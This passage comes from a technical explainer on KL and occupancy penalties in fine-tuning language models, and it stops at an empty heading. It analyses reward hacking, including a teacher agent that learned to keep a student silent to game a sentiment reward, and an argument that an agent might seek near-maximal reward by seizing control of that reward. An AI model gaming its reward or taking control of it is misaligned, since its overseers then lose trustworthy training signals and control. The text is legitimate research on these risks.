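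Rewards at every step make the problem worse because they allow a larger total KL. The earlier limit of 1/β on the optimal policy's total KL applies when the reward for the whole response is between 0 and 1. If each of T steps can earn up to 1, the total reward can reach T and the limit becomes T/β. A small saving on each dose can therefore offset the KL penalty for a small divergence at every step, however long the episode lasts.

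Part of the gap may come from the implementation. The paper describes action-level regularization as a term added to the loss, and such a term doesn't discourage the policy from moving into states where it disagrees more with the reference.

### A guarantee for occupancy penalties

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true reward. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and true rewards under the reference policy, let σ_true and σ_proxy be their standard deviations there, and let χ² be the divergence between the state-action occupancy measures. If the new policy never takes an action in a state where the reference never takes it, then

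gain in true reward / σ_true ≥ (1/r) · [ gain in proxy reward / σ_proxy − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ].

The proof first rescales both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference. Subtracting r times the true reward from the proxy leaves a remainder with mean 0 and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to a different occupancy measure can change the remainder's mean by at most √((1 − r²)χ²). Any proxy gain above this amount must come from a gain in true reward.

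When the right side is positive, the true reward has improved. This is a reason to optimize the proxy with a penalty on the square root of χ², and the penalty can be weaker when the correlation r is higher. But in some environments no policy makes the right side positive, even though a better policy exists. The designer also has to estimate r, which depends on the true reward.

### Why an action-level penalty has no such guarantee

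A second theorem in the paper shows that the usual action-level penalties cannot guarantee an improvement in true reward. It covers KL, χ² and every other *f-divergence* (a family of measures built from probability ratios), as well as any increasing function of the average divergence per step. For each of these penalties, there is an environment where some policy raises the penalized objective but lowers the true reward.

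The proof uses an environment with four states, and the policy's choices matter in only one of them. In this "good" state, the true reward is 1 and the proxy is −1. One action leads to a "bad" state, where the true reward is −1, the proxy is 1, and the agent stays forever. The two rewards agree in the other two states, which keeps the rewards positively correlated overall.

Suppose the correlation is 0.5 and each step counts 0.99 times as much as the one before. In the good state, the reference takes the harmful action with probability 1% at each step, and the new policy raises this to 2%. The weighted share of time in the bad state rises from 12.5% to 16.7%, so the proxy reward rises by 0.083 and the true reward falls by 0.083. The KL is 0.0039 nats in the good state but averages 0.0003 nats over all steps, so the new policy scores higher on the regularized objective even at β = 200.

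A longer horizon makes the KL penalty even weaker. If each step counts 0.999 times as much as the one before, and the two probabilities are 0.1% and 0.2%, the loss of true reward is the same but the average KL is a tenth as large. The occupancy penalty works correctly in the first version, where χ² is 0.028. The penalty from the lower bound is then 0.144, which outweighs the gain of 0.083.

The theorem depends on averaging the KL over steps. The sum of the discounted KLs is about 0.03 nats in both versions, so a longer horizon doesn't make a penalty on the sum disappear. The occupancy KL in the first version is 0.014 nats. It cannot exceed the discounted sum, because merging different histories that lead to the same state cannot increase KL.

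For a given β, an occupancy KL penalty is never larger than a penalty on total KL. But it ignores differences in how the agent reached a state, so a designer can make it strong without blocking harmless changes. The theorem doesn't rule out control through a tight cap on total KL, which still limits how much the probability of any event can change. A long task may need a large total, though.

### From chatbots to agents

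For a chatbot that writes a single response, the two kinds of penalty coincide, so the chatbot column has no separate occupancy results. If we treat the whole response as one action, the two policies' occupancy measures can differ only in the responses, because the prompt comes from the same distribution under both.

The KL versions are also equal when each token is a separate action. Only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text, so by the chain rule the occupancy KL equals the sum of the per-token KLs. The total KL in the standard objective already measures how much fine-tuning changes which texts the model reaches.

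Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the summed per-step KL equals the occupancy KL in environments with no randomness and only one route to each state. They expect the two penalties to diverge for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, but whether they do depends on how the state is defined. If the state is the full transcript, random tool outputs have the same probabilities under both policies and add no KL, so the two remain equal. They differ when the state is outside the transcript, such as a patient's glucose or the files on a computer. Many series of commands can leave the same files, and a transcript penalty is the same for harmful and harmless results if the commands were equally likely under the reference.

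Small differences per action can add up in language-model agents. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), the base model assigned the trained agent's individual actions about the same probability as its own. Yet the log of the ratio of the trained agent's probability to the base model's added up to about 228 over the trained agent's successful runs, compared with 26 over the base model's. The paper suggests this accumulation may be how training lets an agent solve tasks that the base model fails even in many attempts, without improving every action.

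A cap on each token's KL can still allow large changes in outcome, because the resulting limit on a whole turn's KL grows with the turn's maximum length, as *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) shows.

### Chi-squared divergence and rare behavior

The choice between KL and χ² matters most for behavior that is very rare under the reference policy. KL grows in proportion to the log of the probability ratio, while χ² grows with the ratio itself. Raising an event's probability from one in a million to 1% gives a KL of 0.08 nats, about four times the 0.02 nats from shifting a 50–50 choice to 60–40. The χ² values for the same two changes are 100 and 0.04, a factor of 2,500. The square root in the penalty reduces this factor to 50, which is still far larger than the factor of four under KL.

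In the gridworld, switching the state-action occupancy penalty from KL to χ² raised the true reward from 6.86 to 9.17. In the chatbot, the switch improved the median score only slightly, but χ² was more reliable. It beat the reference at every penalty strength tested across a hundredfold range, while KL did so at only two. When GPT-4o-mini compared the trained chatbots' answers with the reference's, it preferred the χ² chatbot's answers between 52% and 54% of the time across five seeds. For the KL chatbot, the range was 12% to 54%, because reward hacking occurred in one seed.

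In the chatbot comparison, the researchers put both penalties in the loss and estimated KL with the k3 formula, which gives the weaker restraint on rare behavior described earlier. The comparison therefore does not test the standard reverse KL penalty, and part of the advantage of χ² may come from how they implemented KL.

### The difficulty of estimating occupancy

Standard code can compute action probabilities directly, but the occupancy measure depends on the whole environment. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train a second network, a *discriminator*, to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the reference policy's. A perfectly trained discriminator outputs the log ratio of the two occupancy measures. Each training round requires new runs of both policies, and the researchers had to clip the discriminator's contribution to the reward to avoid numerical errors.

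A stronger occupancy penalty can make results worse. In glucose control, the policy trained with the state-action KL penalty scored −48.9 at the best penalty strength. With a penalty 20 times stronger, it scored −127.3, well below the reference policy. Strengthening an exact penalty would pull the policy back toward the reference, so errors in estimating the penalty probably contributed.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that the original method gave the discriminator too few updates. The discriminator therefore underestimated how unusual some behavior was, and the policies still visited states and actions that the reference policy never did. Additional discriminator training greatly reduced these visits. The discriminator flagged none in the pandemic and glucose environments, but they warn that it may have missed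 rare ones. They also optimized policies for the worst true reward consistent with the assumed correlation, which improved worst-case scores in the same five environments.

### When the reference only imitates a trusted policy

These experiments measure how far a policy strays from its reference. A language model's reference is itself an imperfect imitation of people, trained to predict what they write. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, ask whether a policy that stays close to the imitation also stays close to the people being imitated.

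KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so a fine-tuned policy can stay close to a model that closely imitates people and still be far from the people themselves. Suppose people never take a certain action and the imitation model gives it a probability of 0.001. Then KL(people ‖ imitation) is only 0.001 nats. If the fine-tuned policy takes the action 5% of the time, KL(policy ‖ imitation) is 0.15 nats, but KL(policy ‖ people) is infinite. Training on human data makes KL(people ‖ imitation) small, and a KL penalty keeps KL(policy ‖ imitation) small, but neither limits KL(policy ‖ people).

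The paper's main theorem concerns Solomonoff induction, an ideal predictor that averages over every computable model of the data. A model's initial weight halves with each extra bit in its program. Under the theorem, after any event happens for the first time, some policy can get nearly the maximum reward while its total KL from the predictor stays below a fixed limit. The limit depends on how many bits it takes to describe the event, the reward and a target level of reward, but not on how long the policy then acts.

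The proof pairs each program in the predictor with a modified copy that makes the same predictions until the event happens, then searches for high reward. If the extra instructions take Δ bits, the copy starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's weight. Because the two make identical predictions before the event, no amount of training on data from that period changes this ratio. After the event, at least 2^(−Δ) of the predictor's total weight is on programs that search for high reward, and following them adds at most Δ · ln 2 nats of KL divergence.

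If the extra instructions took 1,000 bits, the limit would be 693 nats, whether the agent then acted for a thousand steps or a billion. An average of only 0.001 nats per token would allow 1,000 nats over a million tokens. A policy can also imitate the reference until the event happens and save its KL budget for afterward.

More training data helps very little. It can make simple events familiar, so that only more complex ones are new. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

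The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training would find it, and nobody can run Solomonoff induction exactly. The result is also worrying only if near-maximal reward is dangerous, for example because the agent could get it by seizing control of its reward. Cohen and colleagues still prefer a limit on KL to one on total variation. A finite KL at least rules out actions to which the reference policy gives zero probability. Under a total variation limit, every action that gains probability is one that maximizes the reward, even when the reference is a perfect copy of the trusted policy.

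### An agent that paid to stop talking

Cohen and colleagues tested whether a real language model has a similar weakness by training an agent to play a teacher in a conversation. The open model Mixtral-8x7B wrote the student's replies and was also the agent's reference. A classifier rated the sentiment of each reply from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. Each episode ended at 256 tokens.

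The researchers first tried a fixed penalty per token but couldn't tune it. Once the agent found a rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning at all. They replaced it with a hard KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole episode. At each token, the agent's network chose what fraction of the remaining budget to use, and a solver mixed the trained and reference distributions to match that amount. The code then subtracted the realized log-ratio from the budget.

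With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty student reply counts as neutral and earns 0.5, so short exchanges fit more rewards into the episode. The agent used much of its budget on the first few empty turns. Further silence added almost no KL, because Mixtral predicted more silence after several empty turns. The agent also made a second one-time change, from double to single spacing, which fit in still more exchanges. With 10 nats, it could not change the spacing or guarantee silence, but it still used almost all of its budget to make empty turns more likely.

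The per-token KL was low later in the episode because the reference policy was conditioned on the same text, so its predictions had changed too. Each token's penalty compares the two policies in the current state, even if the agent's earlier choices led there. A few high-KL tokens can therefore change everything that follows, while the KL stays near zero for the rest of the transcript.

The effect was no weaker in longer episodes. Cohen and colleagues doubled the episode length to 512 tokens but kept the total KL budget the same, which halved the KL available per token. Empty turns remained about as common with the 10-nat budget and became more common with the 20-nat budget. In comparisons of paired transcripts, GPT-3.5-turbo chose the untrained model over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and over the 10-nat agent 85% of the time.

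Under a KL limit of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the reference does only once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that real teachers stay silent through a conversation even that often. If they are right, the agent was further from the human data than from Mixtral, a gap that is possible because KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality.

This evidence supports the part of the argument about steering an imitation into a simple pattern. It does not show that high-reward strategies are generally simple, since silence is simple whatever the reward. It comes from six successful runs in one environment with a deliberately imperfect reward. The runs demonstrate that a small KL budget can permit such a switch, but we can't infer from them how often it happens in frontier training, which uses other rewards and much larger models.

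### A reference that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference policy, the imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). The imitator keeps a set of models of the demonstrator that remain plausible given the data, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. If one model gives actions A and B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.7 and 0.3, the imitator chooses A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.1. With the remaining probability of 0.2, it lets the demonstrator choose.

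If the demonstrator's true policy is in the plausible set, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. Any policy's KL from the imitator is then at least as large as its KL from the demonstrator, so a policy that stays within a KL budget for the imitator also stays within it for the demonstrator. The imitator gives zero probability to any action the demonstrator would never take, so a policy within the budget can't take that action either. The guarantee holds with high probability if the true policy is among the models considered and the threshold for dropping a model is low enough.

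This guarantee requires the agent to sometimes pause and wait for a person. Its requests for help become rare over time, because the cubes of their probabilities add up to a finite number, but they may never stop. Staying close to human behavior may also limit how far the agent can surpass people.

The larger obstacle is that the exact method is computationally intractable, and Cohen and colleagues know of no leading language model trained this way. A group of separately trained models might approximate the plausible set, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every important possibility.

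## Which token choices change when models are trained to reason

In the simulated environments, some policies changed a little at every step and others changed a lot at a few steps. For language models, researchers can tell these cases apart by comparing the trained model's probabilities with the original's at every token. Most of these comparisons use models trained on math problems by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks the final answer. A few percent of the token choices account for most of the gain in accuracy, even in models trained without a KL penalty.

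### Comparing two models on the same text

The researcher takes a finished response, gives both models the text preceding each position, and compares their next-token distributions. Because both models receive the same text, a difference at one position cannot come from different choices earlier in the response.

Which states count depends on which model wrote the text. Reverse KL covers states in the trained model's text, while forward KL covers states in text from the base model (the model before this training). Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) use the trained model's text in *Sparse but Critical*. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) instead uses the base model's text, which can lead into states that the trained model seldom reaches.

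The result also depends on how change is measured. One score in the second paper is the average negative log-probability the stronger model gives to the base model's tokens (cross-entropy). This score is high wherever the base model's entropy is high, even if the two models give identical probabilities. If both give two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, the score is 0.69 nats and the KL is zero.

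Meng and colleagues used *Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence*, which averages the two models' distributions, takes the KL divergence of each from that average, and averages the two results. JS divergence is the same in both directions and never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. This limit stops a few extreme tokens from dominating the statistics, but it also hides how much they add to a KL penalty. If a token's probability rises from one in a thousand to 1, the JS divergence is 0.69 nats and the KL is 6.9. If it rises from one in a million, the JS divergence is still 0.69, but the KL is 13.8. JS divergence can therefore show how many positions changed, but not how the total KL divides among them.

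Meng and colleagues computed the JS divergence between truncated distributions. They kept only the most likely tokens, up to a combined probability of 0.7, both when generating text and when comparing the models. Suppose training raises a token's probability from 0.72 to 0.99 and the other tokens keep their relative probabilities. Truncation leaves only that token in both distributions, so the JS divergence is zero, although the KL divergence between the full distributions is 0.28 nats. When the researchers repeated the measurement on estimates of the full distributions, most positions still showed almost no change.

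### Where the changes occur

The main comparison used Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and two versions of it trained with RLVR. One used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that removes the KL penalty and raises the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28. The other, SimpleRL, used a more tightly constrained form of GRPO. The models were tested on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult high school competition, with 32 responses per problem.

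Divergence was near zero at more than 83% of token positions after DAPO and at over 98% after SimpleRL. On average, it was highest near the start of a response, fell through the middle and rose slightly at the end. The researchers connect the early changes to the choice of approach and the late ones to formatting the answer and stopping. Individual responses varied widely, with large changes scattered throughout.

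The same word's probability can change substantially at some positions and barely at others. "The" was among the most frequent words at high-divergence positions, but the models agreed closely at most of its occurrences.

Even at the positions that changed most, training mainly reordered the base model's most likely tokens. Where JS divergence exceeded 0.1, the trained model's top token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time after DAPO and more than 90% after SimpleRL. In about 30% of cases, it was already the base model's top token. Only about 5% of DAPO's top tokens at these positions had a probability below 1% under the base model, and almost none of SimpleRL's did.

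Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of the same base model on 42,000 solutions distilled from DeepSeek's R1 changed far more positions than reinforcement learning did. Divergence was higher throughout the response, and the new top choices more often came from outside the base model's leading candidates. With equal amounts of data and equal numbers of training steps, the relative change in the weights was about 2.4 times as large after SFT as after reinforcement learning for the 32-billion-parameter model, and about 7 times as large for a 7-billion-parameter model.

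The changes became more concentrated as training went on. Across checkpoints from a DAPO run, the largest 5% and 1% of divergences grew faster than the rest.

### Swapping tokens between models

The large changes at a few token positions may not be what improves accuracy, since small shifts at the other positions could also add up. To test this, Meng and colleagues generated responses with the base model but sampled the next token from the trained model wherever the JS divergence between the two models' next-token distributions exceeded a threshold. The base model then continued from the new text. They also ran the reverse experiment, inserting the base model's tokens into the trained model's responses.

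The table shows the average number of substitutions per response that brought accuracy to about the other model's level. The counts exclude positions where both models picked the same token.

| Test and training method | Base accuracy | Trained accuracy | Swaps that recover the gain | Swaps that erase it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | 8% | 26% | 38 (3.9% of tokens) | 29 (5.0%) |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | 8% | 45% | 280 (7.8%) | 173 (10.1%) |
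| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | 5% | 13% | 13 (1.5%) | 31 (4.7%) |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | 5% | 32% | 230 (6.5%) | 181 (9.9%) |

Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps grew, and even the first few had a measurable effect. On AIME 2025, the base model with 13 of SimpleRL's tokens swapped in scored above 14%, slightly better than SimpleRL.

The forward experiment shows that the small shifts were not needed to recover accuracy, since accuracy recovered even when the base model chose the unswapped tokens. Those shifts could have been large in total. If the threshold of 0.03 used for SimpleRL on AIME 2024 had applied to KL, 900 unswapped tokens could have contributed 27 nats, which would be enough to change the outcome completely. The reverse experiment is weaker evidence on its own, since many kinds of disruption can lower accuracy.

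A sparse change can still have a large total KL. Suppose that at each of 38 positions, the trained model always picked one particular token to which the base model gave a probability of one quarter. Those choices alone would add 53 nats to the total.

Any experiment that swaps the trained model's tokens into another model's response will recover some of the accuracy gain, because enough swaps turn one model into the other. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) had both models always pick their most likely token, and substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two disagreed. This procedure must reproduce the trained model's response word for word, so it recovers the accuracy gain exactly.

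On text from the base model, the base model and the model trained to reason had different top choices at only 1% to 4% of positions in four pairs of models. Substituting random tokens from the base model's top 20, instead of the trained model's choices, did no better than the base model alone and often did worse. This shows that the choice of token matters, but the control is weak because many of the top 20 tokens may be poor continuations.

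Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, used a stronger control. They studied Qwen3-4B on 120 AIME problems, where RLVR had raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. They let the base model generate each response but substituted the trained model's top token wherever the two models' top tokens differed, which was at about 4% of positions. Accuracy rose to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%). The altered responses averaged 6,217 tokens, close to the trained model's 6,504 and nearly twice the base model's 3,248. A few substitutions had changed how the base model wrote the rest of the solution.

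Every altered response began with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word. Starting the base model's responses with that word, and changing nothing else, raised accuracy to 13.2%. Keeping that opening and using the base model's own top token wherever the two models later disagreed raised it to 14.7%. The difference between 14.7% and 18.4% therefore comes from which tokens the trained model chose, not just from less randomness at those positions.

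The first tokens of a response appear to matter more on easier problems. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) compares models on trained-model responses to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. KL in both directions was highest at the first two tokens, and fixing the opening recovered much of the gain in accuracy. On the harder AIME problems, opening with "Alright" recovered only 35% of the gain.

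Simple rules did not reproduce the later choices. The trained model writes "Wait" much more often than the base model, but when Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to write it at positions suggested by their analysis, accuracy fell to 4.5%. They also examined altered responses that solved problems the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. About three quarters of the substitutions in these responses were ordinary changes of wording. The experiment tested the substitutions together, so some of these changes may have had no effect on the answer.

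The trained model had also lost more variety than the accuracy gain required. Over 256 attempts per problem, it solved 61.4% of the problems at least once, while the mixed method solved 67.5%. The mixed method needs more computation per attempt because it runs both models at every token.

### Why most choices stay the same

DAPO has no KL penalty toward a reference model, yet most of its token distributions barely changed, so the penalty alone cannot explain why changes are sparse. The penalty may make them sparser, but comparing DAPO with SimpleRL, which has the penalty, cannot establish this. The two runs also differed in clipping and training data, and SimpleRL improved less on AIME 2024, by 17 points compared with 37.

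Meng and colleagues isolated the effect of clipping more cleanly by training a 7-billion-parameter math model with DAPO twice without a KL penalty, once with an upper clipping limit of 1.2 and once with 1.28. The tighter limit left more token positions nearly unchanged, but the largest divergences were larger. The looser limit changed more of the choices the base model had been confident about and more often promoted tokens to which the base model had given low probability.

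Clipping affects how changes spread, but its limits move with the policy, so it does not keep the final policy close to the original.

Another cause is that the model learns from text it writes itself. An update that rewards a sampled token raises that token's score in proportion to 1 minus its probability, so a token with a probability of 0.999 gets only 0.001 of the maximum increase. Its alternatives would get a much larger increase if sampled, but the model samples one of them only once in a thousand tries. In SFT, every time one of those alternatives appears in the training data, its score rises by almost the maximum, however rarely the model would sample it. The denser changes after SFT fit this explanation, although SFT also uses a different objective and, in this case, another model's solutions.

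At most positions in a reasoning text, the model is confident about the next token. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured this with *entropy*, the average of −ln p over the possible next tokens, weighted by p, the probability the model gives each one. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and 0.69 nats when the choice is a coin flip. In over a million tokens from Qwen3-8B, it was below 0.01 at about half the positions and above 0.67 at a fifth. The uncertain positions often held words that direct the argument, such as "however", "suppose" and "because". Tokens at the confident positions often completed a word or a mathematical expression.

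The reward limits the changes further. GRPO and DAPO give every token in a response the same credit. If two wordings lead to correct answers equally often, the updates that favor one or the other cancel on average, leaving only random drift. A wrong digit in a calculation can ruin the answer, but training has little to correct if the base model already gets the digit right almost every time.

Wang and colleagues tested which tokens matter for training by running DAPO with updates from only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 70.7% accuracy on six math benchmarks, compared with 66.6% when trained on all tokens. The gain fell to 3.0 points for a 14-billion-parameter model and 0.5 for an 8-billion-parameter one. Training on only the other 80% of tokens worked much worse.

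DAPO mostly preserved which positions the model was uncertain at, even when all tokens contributed to the updates. In responses from a trained 14-billion-parameter model, 87% of the highest-entropy positions were also among the base model's highest-entropy positions, compared with 20% expected by chance.

The most likely reason that training changes few token choices is therefore that the base model is already confident at most positions and the reward creates little pressure to change them. Sampling from the policy itself reinforces this, and clipping and a KL penalty may limit the changes further. No experiment here varies all of these factors separately.

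### Penalties that depend on the reference's confidence

If useful changes occur mainly at uncertain positions, a developer could weaken the KL penalty there. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, tried this with an 85-million-parameter model that adds numbers by writing out each step. They first taught it to add numbers of up to seven digits, then trained it with reinforcement learning on eight-digit numbers, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

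The model struggled mainly at a few "critical tokens", where it had to process the extra digit but tended to treat the number as shorter. A mistake at one of these tokens always led to a wrong answer. The model was also less certain there than elsewhere, with certainty defined on a scale from 0 to 1 as 1 minus the ratio of entropy to its maximum.

The researchers multiplied each token's KL penalty by the reference model's certainty raised to a power. With an exponent of 10, for example, a critical token with a certainty of 0.87 would keep 25% of its usual penalty, while an ordinary token with a certainty of 0.999 would keep 99%. In effect, each state has its own β, which is lower where the reference is less certain.

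The weighted penalty gave clearly higher accuracy on eight-digit sums than the standard penalty. It kept the probability of the right choice at critical tokens high, whereas under the standard penalty that probability often fell back toward its original level. The improvement held over a wide range of exponents.

This test favors the method because the errors are few and easy to locate, and the reference is usually uncertain where they occur. The method does not help when the reference is confidently wrong, as the researchers acknowledge, because it would apply nearly the full penalty to the correction.

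*Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to larger models. Its method, Archer, ranks the tokens within each response by entropy. It treats the 20% with the highest entropy as reasoning tokens, with no KL penalty and a clipping range of 0.5 to 1.5. It treats the rest as knowledge tokens, with a KL coefficient (β) of 0.001 and a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2.

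Archer achieved higher average accuracy on six math benchmarks than GRPO without a KL penalty. The table also includes Wang and colleagues' method for the two models the researchers tested it on.

| Starting model | Before training | GRPO | Top 20% of tokens only | Archer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 46.8% | 53.5% | – | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3% | 61.6% | 65.0% | 67.1% |
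| Qwen3-8B | 49.7% | 63.3% | 65.3% | 67.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 53.3% | 68.8% | – | 74.6% |

These gains combine the effects of the penalty and the new clipping ranges. A separate experiment varied only the β for knowledge tokens while training the 1.5-billion-parameter model on programming. The score was 26.6% with no penalty, 29.4% at 0.001 and 26.2% at 0.005. Without the penalty, entropy fell quickly and the model began to repeat itself. At 0.005, the model learned more slowly.

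Changing only the clipping range for reasoning tokens had an effect of similar size. Widening the range from 0.2 to 0.5 on either side of 1 raised the programming score from 27.7% to 29.4%, but widening it to 0.6 lowered the score to 26.0%. Liu and colleagues also report that penalizing every token equally slowed learning and hurt final performance.

Archer still trains the knowledge tokens. When the researchers blocked those updates but kept everything else the same, average math accuracy for Qwen3-4B fell from 67.1% to 66.0%. This small drop suggests that training on these confident tokens helps, even if most of the gain comes from uncertain ones.

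Entropy only roughly separates reasoning from knowledge, because a model can be unsure of a fact or confident in a bad argument. Archer measures the entropy of the policy being trained, while Vassoyan and colleagues measure that of the fixed reference model. As training makes a choice more certain, the token can drop out of Archer's top 20% by entropy, and the penalty then starts pulling the policy back toward the reference at that token.

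Akgül and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with a simpler procedure. They collected a few hundred responses from the base model, then trained it to raise the probability of tokens from correct responses and lower that of tokens from incorrect ones. They did this only at high-entropy positions and kept the probabilities of all other tokens close to the base model's. After training on only tens of problems, the resulting models matched or exceeded RLVR-trained models on math benchmarks. Training can apparently improve a model while changing it mainly at uncertain positions, at least for math problems that the base model sometimes solves.

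### Comparison with the control-theory prediction

KL control predicts that, under a strong penalty, a policy changes most where the reference policy has high entropy and the choice of token affects the expected reward. The measurements fit the entropy part of this prediction well. In Akgül and colleagues' four pairs of models, the base model's entropy was 8 to 13 times higher where the top token changed than where it did not.

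Zhang and colleagues tested how well entropy alone identifies the 10% of positions with the largest KL. The base model's entropy was higher at one of these positions than at one from the remaining 90% about 95% of the time. Where a token falls in the response predicted large KL little better than chance, so the early peak in average divergence is a poor guide to where any particular response will change.

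Even random changes would produce some of this match, which weakens it as evidence for the theory. Suppose the base model is choosing between two tokens and gives one of them probability p. If training adds a small amount d to that token's logit, the resulting KL is about p · (1 − p) · d² / 2. Like the KL in the variance formula, this shrinks as the base model favors one token more strongly, but it does so whether or not the choice affects the reward.

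The second half of the prediction is that how much training changes a token choice depends on the consequences of that choice. The swapping experiments show that the changed choices matter as a group. Meng and colleagues also found some uncertain positions that hardly changed, as the theory predicts when the alternatives are equally good. The addition task gives the most direct support, because its critical tokens were both uncertain and decisive. A similar test on a large model would estimate the chance of a correct answer after each alternative token and compare the differences in that chance with the KL at that position.

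DAPO also overrode some predictions that the base model was confident in. The strong-penalty formula predicts little change at such positions, but it does not apply to DAPO, which has no penalty toward the base model. In the three-step example, a weak penalty allowed the largest change where the reference was confident and usually wrong. SimpleRL's changes were more concentrated at uncertain positions, which is consistent with a stronger penalty. However, tighter clipping also concentrated changes at uncertain positions in the runs without a penalty.

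A small KL penalty can discourage drift that earns no reward, but it would not have prevented training from overriding the reference model's confident choices when other tokens reliably earned more. Raising a token's probability from 1% under the reference model to 100% adds 4.6 nats to the KL divergence. Under the standard objective with Archer's β of 0.001, this subtracts less than 0.005 from a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

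## How fine-tuned models behave on inputs the penalty never sees

A developer who trains a model on math problems computes the KL penalty only on those problems. Because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, an update on math can also change how it answers a medical question or a dangerous request, and the objective neither rewards nor penalizes that change. Reverse KL also ignores states that the new policy never reaches on the training prompts, but prompts outside the training set are a larger gap in the penalty's coverage because users send them all the time.

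### KL on one task and change on another

For a small update, the KL on any set of prompts is about ½ · ΔᵀFΔ, where Δ is the change in the weights and F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly the model's probabilities on those prompts respond to each weight. F depends on the prompts, so the same update can produce a larger KL on prompts outside training. Suppose an update moves a choice on a training prompt from 50% to 55%, which adds 0.005 nats to the penalized KL. If the log-odds of a choice on a prompt outside training respond three times as strongly, that choice moves from 50% to 65%, and the penalty doesn't include the resulting KL of 0.043 nats.

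Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that KL measured on an earlier task's prompts limits how much training on a new task can change the expected reward on the earlier one. If rewards on the earlier task lie between 0 and 1, the change is at most √(H · D / 2), where H is the maximum response length and D is the average per-token KL(old ‖ new) in responses that the old policy writes to those prompts. With H = 500 tokens and D = 0.0001 nats, the limit is 16 percentage points. KL on the new task's prompts gives no such limit unless the two sets of prompts are similar. It could still be a useful predictor, and several teams have tested this by measuring how much a model forgets.

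### KL as a predictor of forgetting

*Catastrophic forgetting* is the loss of old skills when a network learns new ones. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much forgetting SFT and reinforcement learning cause. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on math, chemistry questions or tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task they trained many models with different settings. The reinforcement learning runs used a reward for success and no KL penalty. They then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, covering skills such as general knowledge and coding, and the robot models on opening and closing drawers.

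At the same accuracy on the new task, models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their old skills, while models trained by supervised fine-tuning lost much more. The best predictor of this forgetting was the forward KL, KL(original ‖ trained), measured on the new task's prompts. For the language models, a quadratic curve in this KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

The team also built a toy version of the problem that needed little enough compute to run hundreds of times per method. A small network had to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so many different policies could be perfectly accurate. The team measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on a separate task, classifying pictures of clothes. Forward KL on the digits predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96, and reverse KL with an R²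 of 0.93. Measures of how far the weights or internal activations had moved had R² values between 0.34 and 0.58.

The researchers also used the toy problem to test whether a lower KL causes less forgetting. For each image, they found the perfectly accurate label distribution closest to the network's original predictions, then used SFT to train the network on labels drawn from it. This network forgot even less than the ones trained by reinforcement learning, so choosing low-KL labels was enough to reduce forgetting without changing the SFT method.

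Reinforcement learning tends to find low-KL solutions because it raises the probability of correct responses that the model already writes. If the reference model is right 20% of the time, the closest policy that is always correct has a KL divergence of ln 5, or 1.6 nats, from it. SFT might instead teach the model to always write one particular solution that the reference model wrote with a probability of one in 10,000, which gives a divergence of 9.2 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that an idealized form of policy gradient training converges to the closest policy that is always correct, even without a KL penalty. The proof assumes that the family of policies has a geometry that neural networks generally lack.

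The main experiments measured KL but did not constrain it. Models that happened to have low KL forgot less, but this does not establish that penalizing KL on the new task's prompts would reduce forgetting.

### A weaker correlation in a second study

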